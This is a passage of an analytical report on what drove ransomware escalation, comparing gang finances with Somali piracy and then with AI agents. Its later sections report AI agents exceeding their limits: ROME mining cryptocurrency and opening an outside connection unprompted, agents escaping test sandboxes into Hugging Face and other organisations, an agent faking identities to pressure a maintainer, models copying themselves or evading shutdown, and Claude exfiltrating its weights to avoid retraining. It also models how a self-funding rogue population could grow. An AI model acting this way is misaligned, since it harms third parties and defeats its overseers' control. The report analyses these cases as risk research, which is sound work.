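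The better terms left operators with less to spend on software and staff, since an operator who keeps 10% of a ransom instead of 20% gets half as much. Gangs have also started to extort one another. In September 2026, a group using the name ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Clop's leak site, demanded money and a public apology, and said its demands would increase every 24 hours.

### Damage without higher income

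Very destructive attacks continued after revenue fell. In 2025 an attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, three times the total ransoms Chainalysis found for that year. Access to victims' networks had become cheaper, so gangs could keep attacking on smaller budgets.

Total revenue may have started to rise again in 2026. Multiplying Coveware's average payment by its payment rate gives the average income per case, counting victims who paid nothing. This was about $87,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and $357,000 in the second quarter of 2026, when the payment rate fell to a record low of 19% but the average payment reached $1.88 million. In the third quarter of 2026 it was still at least $195,000. A few huge payments by law firms to the Silent Ransom Group inflated the second-quarter figure,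 and Coveware's clients may not be typical. But the Coveware specialist warned that the total reaching criminals might not be falling and could even be rising.

Victims' refusal to pay for silence could push some gangs back to encryption. Coveware expects this because victims are more likely to pay when they can't operate. Encryption would usually do more damage to a hospital or a factory than data theft. The gangs would be escalating because their income had fallen, which is the opposite of what the reinvestment claim predicts.

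## What made ransomware escalate: the cases compared

Ransomware gangs took a record amount in 2023, but their income fell the next year. If reinvested ransom money drives escalation, their income should have risen again in 2024. A case strongly supports the reinvestment claim if a gang spent ransom money on something that let it do more damage and that it couldn't have got without the money. Few of the cases meet all these conditions.

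### The steps side by side

| Step | New capability | Known cost | Source of the money | Income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoLocker, 2013 | Strong encryption spread through a botnet | A fee per infected computer, amount unknown | Unknown; the botnet came from bank fraud | At least $300,000 in bitcoin |
| SamSam, 2016 | Breaking into whole organisations by hand | Very little | No known earlier crime | $5.9 million |
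| Ryuk, 2018 | Picking rich victims from networks already infected | $300 for a similar program; TrickBot's cost is unknown | Probably bank fraud | At least $26.5 million |
| Maze, 2019 | Publishing stolen data | Probably little more than storage and a website | Unknown | Unknown, but other gangs copied it |
| REvil, 2019–2021 | Recruiting skilled intruders | Deposits of over $130,000 and about $1 million | Probably earlier ransoms | Larger ransoms, including $11 million from JBS |
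| Conti, 2020–2022 | Enough staff to attack many companies at once | Between about $6 million and $31 million | Partly Ryuk's ransoms | At least $180 million in 2021 |
| DarkSide, 2021 | Stopping a fuel pipeline, probably by accident | One stolen password | Little needed | $4.4 million, though the FBI seized most of the coins |
| Clop, 2021–2023 | Using rare flaws to rob many organisations at once | A few hundred thousand dollars for one flaw | Unknown, perhaps earlier ransoms | Probably tens of millions at first, then less |
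| ALPHV's affiliate, 2024 | Stopping payments across American healthcare | One stolen login | Little needed | $22 million, which the operators apparently kept |

REvil and Conti support the claim most directly, because both apparently used ransom money to recruit people. But REvil's deposits were probably a small fraction of its income, and Conti's staff mostly helped it carry out more attacks of the kind Ryuk had already made.

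Ryuk fits only the broader version of the claim, in which any criminal income can pay for a more harmful crime. The Colonial Pipeline attack is hard to fit even into that version, because millions of people depended on the pipeline regardless of what the attackers had bought.

The new methods probably raised income first, and the income then paid for more people to use them. By the end of 2019, criminals had already tried breaking in by hand, choosing rich victims and publishing stolen data. Chainalysis's estimate of total ransoms roughly quadrupled in 2020, though some of that rise may come from better tracking. Conti's payroll and REvil's million-dollar deposit date from 2020 or later.

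Galinkin offers a way to estimate how much money a gang needs. He treats ransomware as a repeated bet. An attacker who starts with savings of b and makes k attacks can expect to finish with

b + k(px − c)

where c is the cost of an attack, x is the ransom and p is the chance of getting it. At his figures, an attack costs $4,200 and has a 30% chance of bringing in $170,404. A criminal with only $4,200 will probably lose it. But a single ransom would pay for 40 more attacks, and the chance of all 40 failing is less than one in a million. After one success, the gang is short of time and skill long before it is short of cash.

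If attacks cost ten times as much, one ransom pays for only four more, and all four will fail about 24% of the time. Savings therefore matter most when attacks are expensive, which may be why Conti's payroll and Clop's use of rare software flaws look like better examples of reinvestment than attacks that began with a stolen password.

### What the rival explanations predict

If cryptocurrency was the main cause, large ransoms should have appeared only once victims could buy large amounts of it quickly. The evidence partly fits, since victims could hardly have paid millions in cash vouchers. Oosthoek and colleagues found that ransom payments tended to come from addresses one or two steps away from reputable exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, so victims could buy bitcoin much as an investor would. Galinkin argues that gangs could demand gift cards if governments regulated cryptocurrency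 out of existence. Home users might be able to pay that way, but Colonial would have needed 8,800 gift cards worth $500 each.

Cryptocurrency explains the timing less well. Bitcoin was already seven years old when Hollywood Presbyterian paid its ransom in 2016. Ransom revenue also fell in 2022 and 2024, when victims could still buy bitcoin easily. Gangs probably needed cryptocurrency to collect large ransoms, but something else determined when they began to demand them.

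Criminals moving in from other fraud should be able to demand large ransoms almost at once, because they already have programmers, launderers and infected computers. Ryuk fits this very well. Locky may be an earlier example. Oosthoek and colleagues cite French court documents according to which its developer also owned BTC-e, a fraudulent exchange. He could therefore create a new payment address for every victim without triggering compliance checks. But SamSam's attackers had no known criminal past, and REvil's team apparently learned the trade through GandCrab, which extorted ordinary people. Prior criminal experience also doesn't explain why bank thieves waited until 2018. They may have needed to see someone else prove that organisations would pay.

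If ransomware escalated through imitation, a method should spread soon after a publicised success, even among gangs that share no money. Double extortion fits this prediction, since other gangs set up leak sites within months of Maze's. The move to large organisations fits less well, because Ryuk appeared two and a half years after SamSam first attacked a hospital.

*Ransomware Reloaded*, a review of 212 academic studies by McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues, instead attributes these changes to better backups, stronger defences and arrests, which pushed criminals into new methods. This explanation fits data theft, which works even on victims with good backups, but it fits SamSam less well, since its attackers got in through weak passwords and known flaws.

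Leaked tools should produce a jump in attacks soon after the leak, including attacks by people with little money. WannaCry and NotPetya are clear examples. In August 2021, an unhappy customer of Conti published an 81-megabyte archive containing its operating manuals, according to *Ransomware*. Oosthoek and colleagues say the manuals let novices break into company networks. But total ransoms fell by about 42% in 2022, when the manuals and some of Conti's source code were public. Leaks probably do more to help new gangs start than to help existing gangs earn. Software was already cheap, and *Ransomware* cites a study that found an average price of $56 for a ransomware program on criminal markets between November 2022 and February 2023.

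It is unclear whether insurers contributed to the escalation, as many people claim. If they did, insured victims should pay more often than uninsured ones. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, a study by the Royal United Services Institute (a British security think tank) and three universities based on a year of interviews and workshops, found no compelling evidence that insured victims are much more likely to pay. *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision* (Cartwright, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) found that opinion was divided. Its model can support either view, depending on how badly the attack interrupts business and whether the criminals have stolen sensitive data. An insurer that covers the cost of restoring systems may make a ransom unnecessary, while one that faces months of claims for lost business may prefer to pay.

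Insurance could still make ransoms larger. SC Media's *No evidence organizations with cyberinsurance more likely to pay ransom* reports that criminals use stolen insurance policies as leverage in negotiations. Professional negotiators made large payments practical, but they also bargain ransoms down, and they were still working when ransomware revenue fell.

Kidnap insurance, which has existed since the 1930s, suggests that insurers can discourage extortion. RUSI's *Insurance as Crime Governance* compares it with cyber insurance, drawing partly on a workshop with 25 specialists. It concludes that kidnap insurers make their clients harder to attack, take control of negotiations and follow shared rules, so that one careless insurer doesn't raise prices for everyone. Cyber insurers had not agreed on how to negotiate, and ransoms may have risen faster as a result. But the specialists thought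 the two crimes were too different for ransomware negotiators simply to copy the kidnapping rules.

If safe havens matter, they should help gangs survive, and gangs should suffer when a haven closes. The first prediction fits well. Police disrupted Emotet, the botnet that had distributed TrickBot, in January 2021, but it was sending large volumes of malicious email again within a year. The second is harder to test. Russia arrested suspected REvil members in early 2022, when revenue fell, but the invasion of Ukraine and the break-up of Conti happened around the same time, so the arrests may not explain the fall. Russia had also tolerated such criminals long before ransoms reached millions of dollars, and gangs could still operate there when revenue fell again in 2024. Because this tolerance hardly changed, it can explain why gangs last but not why they escalated when they did.

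### Why nobody can divide up the credit

These explanations are mostly compatible with reinvestment, and some make it work better. A gang's savings are more useful when brokers have good network access to sell, grow faster when victims can pay millions, and last longer when the local police leave the gang alone.

This makes it hard even to define how much of the escalation reinvestment caused. Imagine a gang that earns $1 million a year with neither savings nor brokers to buy from. It could earn $2 million with either one and $5 million with both. Savings account for $1 million of the $4 million increase if they come first and $3 million if they come after the brokers. A quarter and three-quarters are both reasonable answers, so a precise percentage would mean little even with complete financial records for every gang.

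The data on what made ransomware escalate are poor. *Ransomware* cites a study of 623 incidents by the European Union's cybersecurity agency. For 594 of them, there was no report of how the attackers got in, so nobody can say whether they bought their access or guessed a password. Conti is the only large gang whose spending researchers have been able to reconstruct in much detail. Most of the supposed causes also grew together between 2018 and 2021, so a simple comparison of trends can't separate their effects.

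A better study would look at criminals who gained or lost money through luck. The FBI seized most of the coins from the Colonial attack, and ALPHV apparently cheated one affiliate of nearly $20 million. If affiliates who lost money this way went on to attack smaller victims than similar affiliates who kept theirs, that would be good evidence that savings matter. No published study seems to have made this comparison, and two known losses are too few to settle much.

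### The conditions for escalation

It is easier to say which conditions were present when ransomware escalated, and which of them had weakened when revenue fell.

| Condition | During the escalation, 2016–2021 | When revenue fell, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims willing to pay large ransoms | Increasingly common | Fewer by 2024, especially among victims of data theft |
| A quick way to pay millions | Present | Present |
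| Cheap ways into networks | Present | Present, and getting cheaper |
| A state that leaves gangs alone | Present | Uncertain in early 2022, present afterwards |
| Trust in the gangs among affiliates and victims | Usually enough to do business | Damaged by Conti's leak, the police and ALPHV's apparent theft |
| Money and skilled people | Growing | Still plentiful |
| Rich victims that gangs had not yet tried to extort | Many | Probably fewer |

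In 2024 the gangs had plenty of money and cheap access, but fewer victims were willing to pay and the gangs' partners had more reason to distrust them. The 2022 fall is harder to explain. Chainalysis's figure for the share of victims who paid was higher that year than in any of the next three, so the gangs probably made fewer attacks or received smaller payments. The war and the collapse of Conti could have caused either.

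An attack can be very damaging without most of these conditions, but it needs a way in and a victim that many other people depend on. Trust and willing payers mainly affect whether the attacker profits, which is why falling revenue did not end attacks like those on Change Healthcare and Synnovis.

### Somali piracy as an outside check

Somali pirates also lived on ransoms and saw their income rise quickly and then fall. The World Bank's *Pirate Trails* (2013), written with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and Interpol, estimates that they collected between $339 million and $413 million from 2005 to 2012.

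Reinvestment is better documented among these pirates than among most ransomware gangs. Relatives who pooled $300 for an expedition had little success. An expedition with two small boats and paid crews cost about $30,000, which several investors usually shared. MarineLink reports that the original investors were a very small group around three leaders. From 2008, junior leaders put their shares of ransoms into new operations and outsiders joined them, until more than 250 investors were active at the peak in 2010 and 2011. One former pirate told the World Bank's researchers that he had earned $40,000 from a hijacking and lent half of it to a friend for another expedition, which failed.

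Money did not keep the business growing, though, as the World Bank's figures show.

| Year | Ships hijacked | Average ransom | Total ransoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 42 | $1.4 million | $20–33 million |
| 2009 | 48 | $2.2 million | $57–70 million |
| 2010 | 50 | $3.7 million | $84–90 million |
| 2011 | 31 | $5.0 million | $151–156 million |
| 2012 | 15 | $4.0 million | $36–40 million |

Income peaked in 2011 partly because the pirates started that year with 28 captured ships still to ransom. Hijackings were already falling, as more ships carried armed guards and navies patrolled the area. If investors received the usual 30% of the 2011 ransoms, they had about $45 million, enough for 1,500 expeditions. The pirates could still afford to attack the next year, but their attacks were failing, and they hijacked only 15 ships.

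Safe havens also do not explain the timing of piracy well. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, many years before ransoms became large. Shipowners could buy kidnap insurance and hire specialist lawyers to negotiate, but this did not stop the average ransom from more than doubling between 2009 and 2011.

The comparison with piracy has limits. A shipping company can put guards on a ship for a dangerous voyage, but organisations are exposed to ransomware all year round, because gangs can search millions of them for weak passwords at any time. Nothing has yet reduced successful ransomware attacks as sharply as guards and patrols reduced hijackings.

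In 2013 the World Bank study warned that the decline might be temporary, because pirate financiers still had so much money. But pirates hijacked only three commercial vessels off the Horn of Africa in the almost 14 years from the first half of 2012, according to RUSI's *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence of a Past* (2026). They turned to safer crimes such as smuggling arms and migrants, but the Institute for Security Studies cites a 2022 United Nations warning that their networks and knowledge remained intact.

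Somali piracy returned in 2026. In January, ICC's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026) still described the threat as contained by naval presence. By late August, AFP (2026) had counted at least 15 attacks that year, the most since 2013. Pirates had seized six commercial vessels since April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Somali pirates hijack oil tanker off Yemen in latest attack* (2026). Reuters' *Iran-Linked Oil Tanker Attacked by Somalian Pirates* reports that the Iran war had drawn naval ships away and made oil tankers more attractive targets. Two of the ships seized in April had no armed guards, according to allAfrica's *Somali Piracy Returns*. allAfrica's *Somali Piracy Is Back* adds that few pirate leaders had ever faced trial and that cuts in American aid had left many Somalis desperate for income. The World Bank's warning came true 13 years later,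 probably for reasons that had little to do with the pirates' savings.

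## AI agents that extort, earn money or copy themselves: the record of 2025 and 2026

Ransomware gangs and pirate crews had to pay people, but an AI agent needs little more than a model and a computer to run it on, and it might steal both. During 2025 and 2026, criminals used AI agents to extort money, a few agents took resources they had not been given, and researchers got agents to copy themselves onto other machines. A rogue population would have to support itself and make copies with no human directing the work or collecting the money.

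### Criminals who use AI

In August 2025 Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, but did not encrypt anything. The Japan Times (2025) reported demands of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. The criminal's income from these demands is unknown.

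The criminal gave Claude a file of preferred methods, but Anthropic's full report says that Claude also decided how to get into networks, which data to copy and how to word each demand to frighten the victim. Conti had employed hackers, researchers and negotiators to do this work. The report also covers ransomware that another criminal wrote with Claude's help.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig described an operation it named JadePuffer, calling it the first ransomware attack in which a language model did all the technical work. According to Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, the agent entered a server through a known flaw, searched for passwords and moved on to a company's database. When a login failed, the agent found the bug, rewrote its code and logged in within 31 seconds. Sysdig thinks no human could have done this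 so fast. The agent then encrypted more than 1,300 records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases.

A human still chose the victim and set up the servers behind the attack, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*. Accounts differ on who obtained the database login. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world’s first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* says a human obtained it in an earlier, unrelated break-in, while Business Standard describes the agent collecting credentials itself. If a human supplied the login, the agent did roughly the job of an affiliate who buys access from a broker.

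JadePuffer probably earned nothing from this victim. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is one that explanatory articles often use as an example. In Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory*, Sysdig's Michael Clark says the model may have reproduced the address from its training data, or the criminal may have controlled it. The second explanation would require the criminal to own the address used in the articles, because Bitcoin addresses are too long for two to match by chance. The agent also failed to save the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. As with WannaCry, the attack could do a lot of damage even though its payment system hardly worked.

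In Mint's *New AI agent can hack systems and deploy ransomware without human help*, Sysdig's researchers say an attack now takes no more skill than running an agent, and costs almost nothing if the agent uses stolen access to an AI service. This would weaken one of a ransomware gang's best reasons to hold savings, which is to survive a run of failed attacks. In the earlier example, five failures in a row cost a gang $120,000 in labour. If an agent could do the work for $500 an attack, they would cost $2,500.

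### Agents that took resources

ROME is the best-known case of an AI agent obtaining resources without being told to. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba built it and described its training in *Let It Flow* (2025). The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. ROME's tasks involved writing and running code inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems.

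Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were probing the internal network and producing traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining (doing calculations for a cryptocurrency's network in return for new coins). The team first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the alerts recurred across several training runs, at times when ROME was using tools and running code. The logs showed that ROME had started these actions. In one case it opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone there control the server.

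Nobody had asked ROME to do any of this, and its tasks did not require it. The paper calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of training. "Instrumental" normally describes a step towards some other goal, but it is hard to see what goal mining would have served, since coins would not have improved ROME's score. The paper doesn't report how much ROME mined, who would have received the coins or whether anyone spent them.

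In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) complains that the cause remains unexplained and that the law doesn't require AI developers to allow an outside investigation. Krueger is an AI researcher who campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, but he is right that outsiders have only the team's account. The team and Alibaba did not immediately answer Axios' questions for *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The team tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training. ROME ran on its developers' computers throughout, so they could have shut it down.

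Another agent tried to get money and failed. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the real internet and broken into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes one run in which Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a software package, but needed an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number.

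Claude tried and failed to get money for a phone number, so it found a free email provider instead. Its malicious package then ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. Lack of money delayed the agent but did not stop it, much as ransomware gangs with little money could still get into companies by guessing weak passwords.

### Agents that try to pay their own way

Several projects have given agents cryptocurrency wallets, which let them hold and spend money without a bank account. The most famous of these agents is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. It received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and promoted the coin until the holding was worth over $1 million (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*). The holding was a gift that rose in price, so it is weak evidence of whether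 an agent can earn a steady income.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions Spore.fun, a project in which agents with wallets reproduce and compete. According to the paper, most such projects depend on a single source of income, usually issuing new coins, and could lose it if a platform changed its rules.

They also cite a LinkedIn post whose author claims to have built an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $1.19 an hour. The cheapest agent they mention costs about $1 an hour to run, or $168 a week if it never stops. An agent with that income and that cost would have about $32 a week left. Nobody seems to have audited this claim or the earnings of any other self-funding agent.

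Other evidence on earnings is thin. On the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test that used real freelance projects, the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. Models have improved a lot since then. The index also doesn't compare earnings with running costs, and Qu and colleagues say the field lacks a comprehensive test that does.

Agents can also lose money quickly. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that mistakenly sent someone $450,000 worth of coins instead of a $100 tip. An attacker tricked another agent, AIxbt, into sending about $100,000. Governments generally can't freeze a cryptocurrency wallet as they can a bank account, though they can pressure exchanges and the issuers of some coins. In the earlier model, a wallet might lower *d*, the share of capital lost each year, by making money harder for police to seize, but raise it through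 theft and mistakes.

### The self-sovereign agent

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without humans taking part in its operation. It must have four properties:

- Operational independence: it can carry out tasks without a human supervising it.
- Resource autonomy: it can obtain and spend enough to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
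- Persistence: it can move or copy itself, so that no single company or government can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its methods or tools when conditions change.

The second property requires the agent to break even over some period:

expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts

An agent that only breaks even can keep itself running but can't pay for copies. For a population to last, agents must copy themselves at least as fast as others remove them. In an invented example, an agent earns $300 a week, costs $250 a week to run and needs $200 to set up a copy, so it can make one copy every four weeks. If the authorities take eight weeks to find each agent, it makes two copies first and the population grows. If they take three weeks, it makes none and the population dies out. The survival of agents with small profits therefore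 depends heavily on how long the authorities take to find them.

The paper also considers who would own the copies' earnings. Each copy could have its own wallet, all copies could share one with their developer, or each could keep what it needs and send the developer part of the surplus. Qu and colleagues expect the last two to appear first, because developers would profit from them. If so, the first self-funding agents would probably resemble a criminal or commercial service more than a rogue population, since a human would still collect money.

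The paper calls self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility but acknowledges that no complete example existed in April 2026. It also assumes that the agent keeps the goal its developer gave it. Such an agent could still turn to crime if its developer simply told it to make money and fraud paid best.

### Experiments on copying

Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested whether a model could break into another computer and set up a working copy there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). They gave each agent one prompt telling it to do this. The target was a web server with one flaw that was fairly easy to exploit and no other defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions.

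| Model | Runs, excluding refusals | Working copies | Success rate | What it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | Itself |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% | Itself |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% | A Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% | A Qwen model |

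The Qwen models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their files. Claude and GPT run on their makers' computers and had no access to their own files, so strictly speaking they did not replicate themselves. A rogue agent based on one of them would first have to steal the model.

The success rates also leave out runs where the model refused. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15% and the largest Qwen model's to 7%. But refusals depended on how the researchers worded the request, and the owner of an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing.

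The copies could make further copies. When copies of the largest Qwen model attacked new targets with different flaws, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after a single initial prompt. The researchers had prepared all three target machines, and they stopped the experiment after the model reached them.

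At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself. Successful copying took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long, the copy would need to survive 9 to 17 hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. But real targets would be harder to break into, and they would need powerful graphics processors, which few computers on the internet have. According to the paper, finding such machines is likely to be the main obstacle, but its experiments did not test this.

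The smaller Qwen models need a single processor, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the blogging agent's claimed $200 a week would barely cover the lowest rate. An agent that hijacks a computer pays no rent, so like WannaCry it could in principle spread without earning anything. None of the copies in these experiments had to earn money.

A second set of experiments tested copying within a system the agent already had permission to use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes agents running an online service on a test cluster, a group of computers managed together. Each agent was told to keep the service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down copies of it. The agent succeeded if it set up a separate copy that the process did not affect.

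Fourteen of the 21 model variants never managed this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of runs, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 at 40%. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each model probably had only about ten runs, and chance could explain much of the difference. Many agents kept adding copies where the process was deleting them. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20% of runs but created more excess copies than any other model.

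The rates are low partly because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. But even a perfect score would not have shown that an agent could escape its owner, because the agents had instructions to respond to the shutdowns and the copies stayed on a cluster that the researchers could have switched off.

Neither study shows how likely agents are to copy themselves without such instructions. Air and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by the end of 2025, although the success rate on tests of whether models can copy themselves had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own model files in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

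### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. IST reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and improvised a way to pass information between sessions through public file-sharing sites. It also cites OpenAI's 5 August statement that the agents had collaborated while planning the attack.

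The Hugging Face intrusion is the clearest real case of agents spreading into another organisation's systems and working together. The published accounts don't report that the agents earned any money. OpenAI was paying for the computers, and the agents were trying to do well on a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

In August AISI reported 17 unsanctioned actions by agents in its own cyber tests, 15 of them by a Claude Mythos 5 agent. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project, then invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off some safeguards, so the tests don't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

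IST concludes that the agents in all these incidents were trying to complete their assigned tasks, not pursuing some wider goal. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent assigned to earn money and stay online could become a problem without one.

### Whether a self-funding population exists

By October 2026 nobody had publicly documented a population of AI agents that paid its own costs outside human control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from August, still listed "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers that needed research to establish how realistic they were.

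| Property | Best evidence so far | What nobody has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Days of unsupervised work in the attack on Hugging Face | Months of work without a human sponsor |
| Resource autonomy | ROME's mining and the blogging agent's claimed $200 | An agent that reliably covers its costs |
| Persistence | Copying across four prepared machines | Copies that survive efforts to remove them |
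| Adaptive capability | JadePuffer's 31-second repair | Steady income as markets and defences change |

Outside the laboratory, there is strong evidence only for operational independence, and only over short periods. The evidence for adaptation mostly shows agents fixing errors during a task. In a 48-hour experiment by Liu and colleagues, some agents also rewrote their own basic instructions after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The changes made them slightly harder to trick, but the experiment did not test whether they became better at earning money.

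A small self-funding population could exist unnoticed. Marino and Juels point out that cryptocurrency records may not show whether a human or an agent made a payment. An agent that rented a server and sold blog posts would look much like any other customer. Conversely, an agent that appears independent may have a human behind it. Business Standard reported that JadePuffer's hacker was an AI model "running entirely on its own", although a human had organised the attack.

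## Whether a tolerated rogue AI population would follow the same path

Suppose a few thousand AI agents are running outside human control, covering their own costs and doing nothing worse than petty fraud. Governments leave them alone because hunting them down would cost more than the fraud does. To escalate by reinvesting, as ransomware gangs may have done, the agents would have to earn a surplus, keep it, buy what they lack, find victims who pay more, and survive the response to their escalation.

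| Condition | Ransomware gangs | Rogue AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Earning a surplus | A few ransoms were enough | Only small, scattered earnings so far |
| Keeping it | Affiliates and leaders took most of it | No wages or cars to pay for, but perhaps a human owner |
| Buying what is missing | Brokers, recruits and rented software | The same sellers, plus nearly free copies of skills |
| Finding victims who pay more | Companies that could not operate without their data | The same companies, if they believe the agent will keep its word |
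| Surviving the response | Tolerant states and new names | No known state protector, and a constant need for computers |

### Earning a surplus

iLands, a platform that opened in July 2026, is the largest public trial of agents that have to earn money. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) describes agents that work for people, hire one another and keep what they earn. An agent that runs out of money goes dormant. One company hosts nearly all of these agents and can switch them off, so they are not rogue, but a rogue agent would face much the same problem of finding customers.

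The agents cost very little to run. In September PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote in a post reproduced by Ernie Smith (2026) that more than 27,000 agents were spending an average of about 23 cents a day each. A new agent starts with $3 to $10, which would last two to six weeks at that rate. Only 173 agents had run out of money, but this is weak evidence that the others were earning, because PawLogic was paying much of the cost and the platform was less than seven weeks old.

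In individual cases, agents have mostly struggled to earn money. An agent called Wren offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. By 29 September, Wren had earned nothing and had enough money left for five days, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

An agent called Pip did better. It emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin to ask for work, and he posted the email online. According to newmoney's *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, one reader then gave Pip a $20 job, and another paid it $50 to describe what it is like to be an AI agent. At 23 cents a day, $70 would keep an average agent running for ten months. But Pip earned the money through publicity, and a thousand copies of Pip could not all expect the same. Smith received emails from at least six of these agents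 in two days, so they were already competing for the same customers.

An agent can also cover its costs by stealing computing power. In the summer of 2026 the security company Symantec caught an agent it called Skynet in a trap set for attackers, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*. A human had launched the agent to find exposed AI systems, use them at their owners' expense and mine cryptocurrency. Symantec thought Skynet was designed to sustain itself, "with each compromise capable of funding the next". It is unclear how many systems Skynet took over or whether it made a profit.

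### A growth example

In an invented example, an agent earns $60 a day, costs $50 a day to run and needs $500 to set up a copy. It saves $10 a day. A population of 1,000 such agents saves $10,000 a day, enough for 20 copies, so it grows by 2% a day and doubles in about 35 days. If the authorities shut down 3% of the agents each day, the population shrinks by 1% a day and halves in about ten weeks. In general,

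daily growth = (income − running cost) ÷ cost of a copy − share shut down each day

The result depends heavily on income because the profit is so small.

| Income per agent per day | Growth with no shutdowns | Growth with 3% shut down daily |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0% | −3% |
| $55 | 1% | −2% |
| $60 | 2% | −1% |
| $65 | 3% | 0% |
| $70 | 4% | 1% |

If income rises from $60 to $70, a population that was dying out starts to double every ten weeks. A small improvement in the underlying AI model could raise income that much, so a government that decided the agents were harmless might have to revisit its decision every few months.

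Shutting down 3% of agents a day means the average agent runs for about 33 days. Police took nine months to stop CryptoLocker and about two years to infiltrate ALPHV, so they would have to work much faster to match that rate. But a company that rents out computers can close a suspicious account within hours, without arresting anyone.

In the example, new agents earn as much as old ones. Suppose instead that customers and victims together can supply only $600,000 a day. Starting from 100 agents and growing at 2% a day, the population reaches 10,000 in a little under eight months and takes the full $600,000. After that, each new agent reduces the others' income. At 12,000 agents, each earns $50 a day and growth stops.

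At that point the agents are numerous but poor, because they spend everything they earn on staying online. Their surplus would peak at $100,000 a day, when there are 10,000 agents. A few days' surplus could buy a software flaw like the one Clop reportedly bought for a few hundred thousand dollars. But to save that money, the agents would have to stop copying themselves. If one group stopped copying and another continued, the second group would take a growing share of the customers. The population could escalate this way only if its members cooperated, or if the purchase quickly raised their income.

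The size of real criminal markets would also limit the number of agents. If agents took all the ransoms Chainalysis counted for 2025, the $820 million would cover a year's running costs for about 45,000 agents at $50 a day each. The $14 million it traced to access brokers would cover fewer than 800.

Cooperation could also make growth harder to start. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a population of collaborating agents has to reach a certain size before it can grow. Suppose each agent costs $50 a day to run and earns $45 alone, plus $1 for every 100 others it can share work with. A population of fewer than 500 would die out even without police action, while a larger one would grow. PawLogic reports that iLands agents divided up work and hired one another without instructions, but this is the company's own account of its product. If there is such a threshold, a small population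 that seems to be failing might be only slightly below it.

### Keeping the money and buying what is missing

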